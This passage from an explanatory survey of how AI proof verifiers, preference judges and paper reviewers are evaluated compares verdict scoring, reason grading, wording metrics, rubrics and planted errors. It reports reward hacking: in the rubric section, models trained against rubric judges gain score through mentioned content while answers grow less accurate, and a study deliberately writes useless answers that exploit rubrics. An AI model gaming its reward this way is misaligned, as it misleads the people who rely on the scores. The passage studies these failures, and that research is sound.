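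4. Train the verifier again, multiplying the old reward by the quality score.

Because the rewards multiply, Critic B's right score now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives its analysis a quality score of 0.

On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. If the quality gain is real, a test that scored only verdicts would have missed it. However, the meta-verifier provided both the training reward and the final quality scores, so the verifier may partly have learned what the meta-verifier accepts. New expert grades of the retrained verifier's analyses would be better evidence.

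Meta-verification also checks only the flaws that the verifier alleged. A prompt in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, explicitly excludes from review anything the verifier considered correct. Missed flaws can therefore affect the reward only through the proof score.

The narrower task has a practical advantage, though, because checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. They generated many analyses of each proof, and when an analysis reported a problem, the meta-verifier checked that analysis several times. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses with that score passed the check. If no analysis that reported a problem passed, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases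 or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation.

Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of finding a flaw. If each attempt finds it with probability 0.1, twenty independent attempts will find it 88% of the time. But attempts by the same model aren't independent. If the model cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, all twenty attempts will miss it and the proof will be labeled "correct".

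### Grading the reasons on advanced proofs

Kong and colleagues scored eleven current models twice, first on the verdict alone and then on the verdict and reasons together, to measure how much verdict-only scoring overstates performance. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR. All figures are percentages.

| Model | TPR, verdict | TNR, verdict | TNR, with reasons | Balanced F1, verdict | Balanced F1, with reasons |
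|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 78.4 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

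The average 12.3-point fall in TNR came with a 9.0-point fall in balanced F1. The models that rejected the most proofs generally lost the most. GPT-5.5 at high effort lost 20.2 points of TNR, while Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected the fewest invalid proofs, lost 2.9. Verdict scoring exaggerated how good the models were on this benchmark, but it had little effect on their ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved from third to first when more than the verdict was scored, but led by only 0.2 points.

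The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the four-level grading gives half credit for wrong reasons and three quarters for incomplete ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort averaged 0.75 per right rejection, which could mean that it found the main error every time but always left out a lesser one, or that half of these rejections were perfect and the other half had the wrong reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.92, so at most about 15% of its right rejections can have had the wrong reasons.

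A stricter rule would avoid this ambiguity and come much closer to measuring d. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), GPT-5.5 first states the specific defect that the experts found, then credits a verifier only if it identifies the same defect.

The grader in the study by Kong and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. As a verifier, the same model rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs. Because the expert's note already contains the answer, the model can grade work that it could not have done itself. The 96.7% agreement is therefore evidence that the model compares work with the note reliably, but not that the note is complete.

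The study also suggests what g consists of. In 94 of the 95 cases where GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a valid proof, it was too strict, such as by treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as a real error. The same complaint about a flawed proof would have produced the right verdict. On a subset of doctoral-level problems, models that were better at writing proofs had higher TNR (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to have lower TPR (−0.49). Strong models may therefore seem better at detecting errors partly because they are too strict.

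Rewarding good reasons may improve verdicts too. Kong and colleagues trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on their four-level grades. The verifier trained on grades had a TNR of 72.1%, compared with 67.3% for the other, and a slightly higher TPR. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference in TNR amounts to fewer than five proofs.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

Similar problems arise when a judge chooses between two answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a user who wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred the second of two answers because the first never named the game and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 noticed both problems. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer, but praised it for using emojis and for labelling itself as under 100 characters,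 without counting the characters.

Wang and colleagues found that the two models had similar verdict accuracy across their whole benchmark. But o3-mini scored almost 50% lower when they measured how many of the human experts' reasons each model gave.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's reasons matter when it supplies training rewards. They compared two judges on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reasons. RRM-32B chose the preferred answer 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's right choices had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but performance on other benchmarks improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

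Two judges can differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that bad reasons caused the collapse. Lai and colleagues also compared a small group of judges. The correlation between a judge's verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the performance of the model it trained was 0.37, but it rose to 0.95 when a verdict counted only if the reasons were right too. This contrast is limited evidence, because all the judges had verdict accuracies between about 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that verdict accuracy could hardly have predicted anything.

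Training the judges themselves gives more direct evidence. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for right choices raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of right choices with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it for right reasons as well raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of wrong reasons, at 5.6%, but this may be partly due to familiarity with its own style, because it also prepared the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them.

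### Criticisms of research papers

A review of a research paper also has a verdict, usually accept or reject, and most evaluations of AI reviewers check whether their verdicts match the human ones. This is a poor standard because human verdicts are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

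Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms rather than verdicts. The 2,960 criticisms covered 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' own reviewers, and the rest from three AI models with access to the manuscripts and any submitted code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was, then whether it had enough evidence. They skipped the later questions when a criticism failed an earlier one.

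| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

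GPT-5.2 made more mistaken criticisms than the best human reviewers, but its correct ones were more important. Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and an accept-or-reject verdict contains no information about that. The AI reviewers could submit at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a handicap, but it may have helped the AI reviewers in the last column by encouraging them to leave out minor points.

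Even if two reviewers criticize the same part of a paper, they may not be making the same point. Of the human criticisms, 83.0% concerned a part of the paper that at least one of the three AI reviewers also criticized, but only 46.3% made the same point as an AI criticism. Points that no human had raised made up 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct.

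The ratings are noisy. When a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, the two raters agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on significance 59.9% of the time. Since most criticisms are correct, two raters would often agree on correctness by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28, although another adjustment designed for such lopsided ratings gave 0.82. The averages in the table are more trustworthy than the label on any single criticism. They also cover only the criticisms that reviewers made, so they provide little information about the flaws that everyone missed.

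### A coherent case for the wrong verdict

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *PRIMEAPE* that when a judge's verdict is wrong, its rationale seldom contradicts that verdict, so checking the rationale for contradictions would expose few errors. They collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve judges. In three of the languages, they gave people a sample of the judges' rationales, without the question or the answers, and asked which answer each rationale favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred that same verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from 2%.

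The 2% is low largely because an argument for one answer can't also be an argument for the other. The 87% is more informative, because checking whether a rationale fits its verdict would miss most of the mistakes. These were preferences, though, and only one person labelled each pair, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable disagreements. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that asking for a rationale didn't reliably improve verdicts. It slightly raised agreement with people when judges assessed all five criteria at once and slightly lowered it when they assessed each one separately.

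A useful grade for a rationale therefore has to compare it with the work itself. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, propose a way to do this without a reference explanation. They score three properties:

- **Soundness** is whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A program splits the rationale into separate claims and checks each against the evidence. A conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest claim it depends on.
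- **Coverage** is whether the rationale deals with the issues that matter. A language model lists up to six such issues without seeing the rationale, and each claim can count towards only one of them, so a vague remark can't earn credit several times.
- **Decision support** is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, even if everything that the rationale left out would favour the other side.

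The final score is the geometric mean of the three, so a rationale that fails badly on one can't make up for it on the others. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43, while the ordinary average is 0.63.

The three critics of the circle proof show why each property is necessary. Critic B fails on soundness because its objection is false. A critic that mentioned only the sign-convention slip would be sound but have poor coverage. If it also called the whole proof worthless, it would fail on decision support too, because a fixable slip doesn't justify that verdict.

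Sun and colleagues use a weighted vote for decision support, with correctness given a weight of 0.40 in code and science questions. A rationale that shows only that answer A is more correct doesn't support choosing A, because the other criteria, with a combined weight of 0.60, might all favour B. This makes sense for choosing between two answers but suits proofs badly, since one fatal error invalidates a proof however clearly it is written. Shao and colleagues ask whether the alleged issues justify the score, which suits proofs better.

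Sun and colleagues used their score to train judges on pairs of rationales that reached the same correct verdict, one argued well and the other badly. When they combined this with ordinary training on verdicts, the share of rationales whose conclusions didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. In a separate test, they changed an important fact in an answer and checked whether the judge's assessment changed too. For a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, it did so 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%. This is encouraging because a judge that relied on a stock explanation would fail the test. But as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the written reasons produced the verdict.

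Soundness should transfer to hard cases better than coverage does. Testing an alleged flaw requires following one claim, but listing the important issues requires finding the flaws. If the model that writes the list misses a flaw, a critic that also misses it can still get full marks for coverage.

### When the verdict is enough

On hard flaws, TNR may mostly measure how strict a verifier is, even though the score is repeatable. Verdicts are still worth reporting for the reason usually given, which is that scoring them is fast and objective. Once experts have labelled a set of proofs, anyone can score a new verifier in minutes and get the same number as everyone else. Grading rationales usually requires another model, which has its own errors and biases, and the grading may penalize valid reasons that the reference didn't include.

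Scoring only the verdict is adequate when critics find nearly all the flaws, because g can then have little effect on the score. It can also be adequate for strong models on clear-cut items. On RewardBench 2, a preference benchmark on which leading models were right more than 90% of the time, Lai and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave wrong reasons for only 3.4% of its correct choices when it reasoned before answering.

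They may also be enough for a filter, even one that relies on layout, as long as the next batch of work resembles the last. Training a model against the filter would break that resemblance, since the model can learn to produce the layout the filter favors. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work on RewardBench 2 that fits this distinction between filtering and training. Verdict accuracy predicted how well a judge picked the best of several answers, but often failed to predict how well a model would perform after training on the judge's rewards.

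For hard cases, evaluators can score every verdict and have experts check the reasons for only a random sample of the correct rejections, which still avoids most of the expert work. Multiplying TNR by the share of sampled rejections that name the real flaw gives an estimate of d. For the strict critic at the start of this section, about six rejections in a sample of 50 would name the real flaw, so the estimate would be 0.82 × 6/50, or about 0.10. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues needed less than ten minutes per criticism on average, so checking such a sample might take about a day. The experts should also count unfounded objections, because a critic that lists twenty possible flaws will often include the real one.

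## What goes wrong when a critique is scored by its wording?

Grading a critique's reasons usually means deciding whether they match a known flaw. The simplest way is to compare the critique's wording with an expert's description of the flaw. Methods range from counting shared words to asking a language model whether the two texts describe the same flaw. The simpler methods mostly measure whether a critique is about the right topic, which helps little when descriptions of many different mistakes would use the same words.

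### From shared words to judged matches

The simplest scores come from research on translation and summarisation. BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four words a text shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. BERTScore compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words in context, so it can credit synonyms.

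Researchers still use these scores to compare AI reviews of scientific papers with human ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports all of them except ROUGE-2 and similar variants, and suggests that one system may have had a high ROUGE-1 because its reviews shared the human reviewers' technical terms, even if they stressed different strengths and weaknesses. In *TreeReview* (2025), ROUGE and BERTScore differed little between the reviewing methods compared. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) found that BERTScore was about as high for reviews of two different papers as for two reviews of the same paper. ROUGE was higher for reviews of the same paper, but reviews of different papers naturally use different words, so this shows only that ROUGE is sensitive to topic.

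A keyword checklist looks for particular terms instead of general similarity. A rubric lists written criteria, such as "mentions the sample size", and a model marks each one as met or not met. The most sophisticated method gives a model the critique and the reference flaw and asks whether they match. The definition of a match varies. *FLAWS* (2025) uses two measures. One counts the word changes needed to turn the passage a critic quoted into the passage known to be wrong, and the other has a model decide whether the two passages correspond. Both check which passage the critic quoted, but not what it said was wrong there.

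### One flaw, three critiques

In an invented study, researchers follow heart patients for five years to see whether a drug prevents deaths. They count patients as treated only if they are still taking the drug after 30 days. Everyone else goes into the comparison group, including people who started the drug and died within the month. The drug would appear to save lives even if it did nothing. An expert writes, "Treated patients had to survive 30 days, so the survival comparison favours treatment."

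Three critics review the study:

- The list: "Check the sample size, missing data, treatment dosage, patient selection, survival analysis, statistical power and choice of comparison group."
- The near miss: "Treated patients had only 30 days of observation, so the survival comparison is too short."
- The paraphrase: "Anyone who died in the first month went into the control group, which makes the drug look good."

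Only the paraphrase identifies the flaw. The near miss is false, because the study lasted five years.

| Method | List | Near miss | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (ROUGE-1, F1) | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Embedding similarity (expected, not computed) | Lower | Highest | Lower |
| Keywords: "survival", "comparison", any form of "treat" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Rubric item: "mentions how the groups' survival was compared" | Met | Met | Probably met |
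| Judge asked whether the defect is the same, if it reads carefully | No | No | Yes |

The ROUGE-1 score here is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The paraphrase shares only "the" with the expert's note. Using embeddings would raise its score a little, since "month" is close to "30 days" and "drug" to "treatment". The near miss would probably still score higher because it repeats most of the note.

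The keyword checklist gives the two useless critiques full marks and the correct one nothing. The rubric item is fairer to the paraphrase but doesn't distinguish it from the others. A judge asked whether two critiques "raise a similar concern" could also go wrong, because the near miss does concern survival over 30 days.

### Why easy items hide the problem

Suppose a critic names the right topic with probability t and, when it does, names the right defect with probability c. A score based on the topic will be about t, but the share of flaws the critic finds is t × c.

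On easy items, c is close to 1. If a paper reports that 130% of patients recovered, a critic that mentions the recovery rate has almost certainly noticed the problem. But a survival comparison can go wrong in many ways, including short follow-up, patients dropping out and groups that differed from the start, and reviewers would describe all of these in much the same words.

The topic score can then rank critics in the wrong order. For example, a hypothetical critic with t = 0.9 and c = 0.1 scores 90% but finds 9% of the flaws, while one with t = 0.6 and c = 0.5 scores 60% and finds 30%.

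In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) tested wording scores in a related setting, short answers to open questions. They sorted 8,827 answers into eight classes, from exact matches through partial answers to contradictions, and checked whether each metric gave better classes higher average scores. In 25 pairs of classes, one class was clearly better than the other. The word-overlap metrics and BERTScore reversed roughly half of these pairs, and COMET, a learned metric from machine translation, reversed nine. The team's own metric, CAP, which uses a model to check whether the answer and the reference imply each other, reversed four.

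Comparing individual answers gave a similar result. BLEU gave the better of two answers a higher score 51.6% of the time, and BERTScore did so 56.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The metrics did much worse than guessing on some pairs that were closer in quality. For example, ROUGE-L scored a correct paraphrase above a partial answer only 23% of the time, since a partial answer often copies part of the reference. Yotkova and colleagues conclude that the metrics' limited overall success comes from easy pairs, such as a correct paraphrase and an invalid answer.

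Most of those answers came from a model instructed to produce each type, and a short answer is simpler than a critique. More direct evidence comes from Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They had a model look for errors in answers based on retrieved passages, sometimes showing it the passages and sometimes not. They then scored its reports in two ways:

| | Without the passages | With the passages |
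|---|---|---|
| Report quotes the text that annotators marked as wrong | 95% | 92% |
| Matching model says the complaint identifies the error | 65% | 91% |

If critiques were scored by quote overlap, the passages would seem to have made no difference. Without them, the critic quoted so much of each answer that its quotes usually included the incorrect part, whether or not it had identified the error.

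Kumar and colleagues also paired complaints with errors from unrelated answers, and the matching model accepted only 3 of 300 such pairs, so it doesn't accept everything. But an error from another answer usually concerns another subject, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would accept a complaint that concerns the same sentence as the error but describes a different problem.

### Credit for mentioning the right things

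Rubrics avoid some of these problems because a model can match a criterion to text that words it differently. But they have their own bias, because they mostly reward what a text contains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 rubric items used to train models on medical and science questions. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require an answer to be true or to leave something out carried 8.6%.

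After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of the more heavily weighted presence items, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the absence items, down from 51.6%. On these figures, the gain on presence items adds about 13 points to the overall score, and the loss on absence items subtracts about 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence item, its overall score would have risen by about 9 points.

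Using a stronger training judge didn't remove this bias. In the medical run with the stronger of two judges, a panel of frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it graded with the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. As Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't prove that the imbalance in the rubric caused the decline. They didn't train on a rebalanced rubric, which would have tested this directly.

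The lack of absence items matters even more for critics, because half of the target quality is avoiding false objections. A rubric can list the flaws a critique should mention, but not every false objection a critic might make. One general item that penalises unfounded objections would help, provided it carried enough weight and the judge could check each objection against the work. The critic that lists every topic would then lose points for each irrelevant one.

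Models also award points for things a text doesn't contain, which Fan and Yoon (2026) call vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One rubric point is for asking where the patient lives, but a response that only notes that guidelines differ between regions still gets it.

Fan and Yoon tested this on 1,000 responses that a judge had credited during training. GPT-5.5 edited out everything that satisfied the relevant criterion but left general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the point 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When the edit instead removed only general remarks, they awarded it 93.1% and 95.0% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's rate was only 11 percentage points lower when the required content was removed than when the general remarks were. Some edits may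 have left traces of the required content, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

Loose wording is part of the cause. A response that notes regional differences arguably "considers the patient's location", but it clearly doesn't "ask for" it. Fan and Yoon make the criteria more precise and have the judge score separately whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. The final score is the lowest of the three. In the heart study example, the near miss might score well on content because it discusses survival over 30 days, but the study's follow-up was five years, so the near miss would get zero for support and therefore zero overall.

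Mahmoud and colleagues found the same topic matching among 53,447 points that a training judge awarded but the whole panel rejected. In 21.1% of these cases, the judge checked only whether the response was on the right broad topic. In another 32.9%, the criterion had several parts and the judge awarded the point for meeting only one. The stronger training judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

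In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such weaknesses. A model saw each rubric and wrote an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. It also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. They classed nearly 99% of model-written rubrics as exploitable, but their definition is broad. It includes any rubric on which the honest answer failed to outscore the useless one by at least 0.20.

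Among 12,147 training cases in which the higher-scoring answer was actually worse, a third involved false or harmful content that no criterion penalised, and 29% depended on loosely worded criteria, such as "mentions in some way". In 14%, the answer key was at fault. Missing requirements accounted for no more than 1%, so requiring answers to mention more things would hardly have helped. Repairing a rubric helped, but after the first repair the model exploited the rubric in a new way in 247 of 293 cases.

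Rubrics written by human experts can also be flawed. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. GPT-5.5, playing a panel of different specialists, judged which criteria were essential, so some of the 10 may reflect differences of opinion. If a rubric for critiques had this fault, a critic could miss the fatal flaw and still score well by pointing out minor ones.

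### Real flaws that the reference leaves out

Comparing a critique with a reference can also make a good critic look bad, because a real flaw that the expert didn't write down counts as a false alarm.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows how misleading this count can be. The experiment tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer and recorded whether the answer adopted it. If a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the claim, this was scored as a false alarm. People reviewed 25 of these supposed false alarms and found no genuine ones. In 22 cases the answer contained a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. With only 25 cases, the true share of genuine false alarms could still be as high as about 12%.

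A reference compiled from many reviewers can be incomplete too. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) collected 1,905 limitations of 414 research papers from peer reviews and later citations, leaving out any that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Its system had a precision of 40.3%, meaning that about 60% of its criticisms matched nothing in the collection. The research team classified 100 unmatched criticisms themselves:

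| Why the criticism didn't match | Share |
|---|---|
| Too specific | 40% |
| Plausibly valid, but missing from the reference | 27% |
| Already acknowledged in the paper | 20% |
| Factually wrong | 13% |

If that sample is typical, counting the plausibly valid criticisms as correct would raise precision from 40% to about 56%. A team has an interest in finding its own system's criticisms valid, so independent experts might give a lower figure. Still, when Kim and colleagues' scientists assessed AI reviews of papers in *Nature* journals, they judged most of the points that no human had raised to be correct.

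These omissions lower some critics' scores more than others. Suppose 80% of one critic's objections are valid, but the reference contains only half of the valid ones because many are subtle. Its measured precision is 40%. Suppose a weaker critic mostly finds obvious flaws. Only 60% of its objections are valid, but the reference contains 90% of those, so its measured precision is 54%. A weaker critic could outscore a better one in this way wherever experts miss hard flaws more often than easy ones.

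A more sophisticated metric won't necessarily fix this. When Yotkova and colleagues applied CAP to answers from three language models, exact answers averaged between 91 and 99 out of 100. Correct answers that differed from the reference, such as a different set of three European cities, averaged between 27 and 32. CAP measures whether one answer implies the other, and a valid alternative usually doesn't imply the reference answer or follow from it.

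### Checking the place and the explanation

A capable model can usually tell whether a critique states a known flaw if the reference describes the flaw precisely. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model compared reported software vulnerabilities with evidence about known ones. It agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 reports and wrongly rejected a match in the other two. A check of every match it accepted in the full evaluation found one mistake.

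*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used a model to separate reviews that identified a specific flaw from reviews that raised some other concern. The model agreed with a human on 95 of 100 reviews and was too strict on the other five. By the human's count, only 44 reviews found the flaw, but all 100 raised some concern. A metric that rewarded any plausible criticism could therefore have given the reviewers a perfect score.

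In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) make the match stricter by checking the location and the explanation separately. They plant errors in research papers and ask AI systems to review the papers. Each review comment quotes a passage and explains what is wrong with it. A program first checks whether the quotation and the altered text overlap by at least 75%, allowing for small differences. If they do, a model compares the explanation with the known error and rates the match from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or more counts as finding the error.

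This would reject the list in the heart study, because the list quotes nothing. The near miss could pass the first check by quoting the 30-day rule, but should fail the second. The exact overlap threshold hardly matters. On 58 planted errors in mathematics papers, lowering it from 75% to 50% increased the number of comments that passed the first check from 138 to 377, but only two more errors counted as found, because the judge of explanations rejected nearly all the extra comments.

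That test kept the rating cut-off at 3, so it doesn't measure how many half-right explanations pass. The location check can also reject good critiques. If someone alters a definition on page 3 and a critic notices that a proof on page 9 no longer follows, the critic may quote the proof and get no credit.

A larger gap is that the benchmark measures only recall. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the planted errors. When it commented on an unaltered passage, Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell without experts whether it had found a flaw in the original paper or invented one, so they didn't measure precision. Measuring only recall favours systems that comment a lot. In a separate test on conference papers, the same system averaged 19 comments per paper. Two other systems, which report only their five to ten most important points, found about a fifth and a quarter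 of the planted errors but may have wasted far less of a reader's time.

User feedback on a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on a different model, suggests that false alarms are a real problem. Users disliked 283 comments and liked 407. A model sorted the disliked comments by probable reason and labeled 38.5% as false positives, 17.3% as trivial, 15.2% as demands for unreasonable detail, and 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures can't be used to estimate precision.

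### Asking several judges

Even a low rate of false matches becomes serious when a critic makes many comments. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of irrelevant comments as matches, and each error is independent of the others. A critic with five irrelevant comments then has a 41% chance of getting credit for finding the flaw, and one with 19 has an 86% chance. Requiring two judges to agree would reduce the error rate per comment to 1% and those chances to 5% and 17%, if the judges made their mistakes independently.

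Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a serious error. The models listed up to five problems in each paper. A list counted as correct only if two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, agreed that it included exactly the error the authors had described.

Gemini was a much more lenient judge than o3. When o3 was also the model looking for errors, Gemini judged that it had found the known error in 80.4% of papers, compared with 50.2% for o3 as judge and 48.2% for both together. Gemini's vote removed few of the matches that o3 had accepted, so o3's judgments in effect determined the result for its own reports.

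Some of Gemini's extra matches were guesses. In one case, the authors said only that equation 13 was wrong, and the critic reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation. Gemini called it "extremely likely" that this was equation 13. Rejecting the match is safer, but the critic may have been right. No experts checked the disputed matches, so the true rate could lie between the two judges' figures or outside them.

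Comparisons between critics held up better than the absolute scores. Both judges ranked o3 first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last, though they disagreed about the order in between. Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern on a set of news summaries. Changing the matching model lowered the measured share of errors found by about 20 points, whether or not the critic had seen the source article. Researchers can therefore trust a wide gap between two critics more than an absolute score, such as a finding that one critic catches half of all flaws.

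Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a separate grading model was confidently wrong. The median score of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of them. These were the grading model's most confident errors, so they may be unusually easy for other judges to make too. A critique that uses all the expected terms but narrowly misses the flaw could mislead judges in the same way, and a unanimous vote for it would then be weak evidence that the critic had found the flaw.

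## Can planted errors stand in for the errors of real work?

Comparing critiques with known flaws requires finding or planting those flaws first. Experts can find some in real work, but this takes a long time and they never know how many they missed. Planting errors is quicker. Someone alters a sound piece of work, records the change and checks whether a critic reports it, so recall is easy to calculate.

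People usually want to know how many accidental mistakes the critic would find. Its score on planted errors can differ a lot from that figure, because whoever plants the errors decides what kinds there are and how well hidden they are.

### How to plant an error

*FLAWS* is a good example because its team documented every stage. They started with 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference, expecting peer-reviewed papers to have fewer errors of their own. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each worked through the papers as follows:

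1. List the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, rewrite one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds. The error must be conceptual, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone.
3. Discard edits that openly admit the error or only restate a limitation the paper already had.
4. Discard edits that look too easy to spot.
5. Find every other passage that the error affects, so that a critic can get credit for quoting any of them.
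6. Search the altered paper for the error in a fresh session, and discard the error if the search succeeds.

The result was 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Critics could return up to ten suspect passages per paper. GPT-5 did best, including the error among its passages 39.1% of the time and ranking it first 9.0% of the time.

Some planted errors aren't real errors. In *FLAWS*, human annotators accepted 110 of 118 sampled errors, and most of the other eight restated an assumption or a known limitation. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their own planted errors and judged 33 valid, two invalid and five ambiguous. If that sample is typical, a critic that found every real error and ignored the rest would score between 82.5% and 95%, depending on how many of the ambiguous errors are real.

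A planted error can also leave traces that make it easy to catch for the wrong reason. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates bugs planted in machine learning code from 1 to 5 for realism. Those rated 1 are overt sabotage with made-up comments to justify them, which a critic could find just by noticing that the comments are odd. Bugs in the middle of the scale use a real technique in the wrong place, such as shuffling the inputs without shuffling their labels. Only those rated 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes.

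*WitnessGym* (2026) tested directly for traces of planting by having two models try to tell 700 planted bugs from 700 historical ones, matched by project and edit size. To check that the models could notice such traces, the researchers added conspicuous artifacts to the planted bug in some pairs. The paper concluded that the planted bugs resembled the real ones. But a planted bug can look as natural as a real one and still be much easier or harder to find.

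For very simple tasks, researchers can measure exactly how well planted errors match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this for multiplication. The study took 100 solutions in which a model had made a calculation error, cut each one off just before the error, and generated 10,000 planted errors at that point. Nearly all of the model's own errors turned up among the planted ones, yet training on planted errors didn't teach models to correct themselves. Training is a different use from evaluation, but the result is a reason not to assume that similar errors are interchangeable. Nobody could run the same check on research papers, because the same mistake can be worded in countless ways.

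### False alarms

Recall alone favours critics that comment a lot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools. Five of the results show this bias.

| System | Planted errors caught | Comments made | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
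| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The other comments could describe real problems in the original papers or invented ones. Litvak didn't check them, so the table can't show whether GPT-5.5 is the best reviewer or just makes the most comments.

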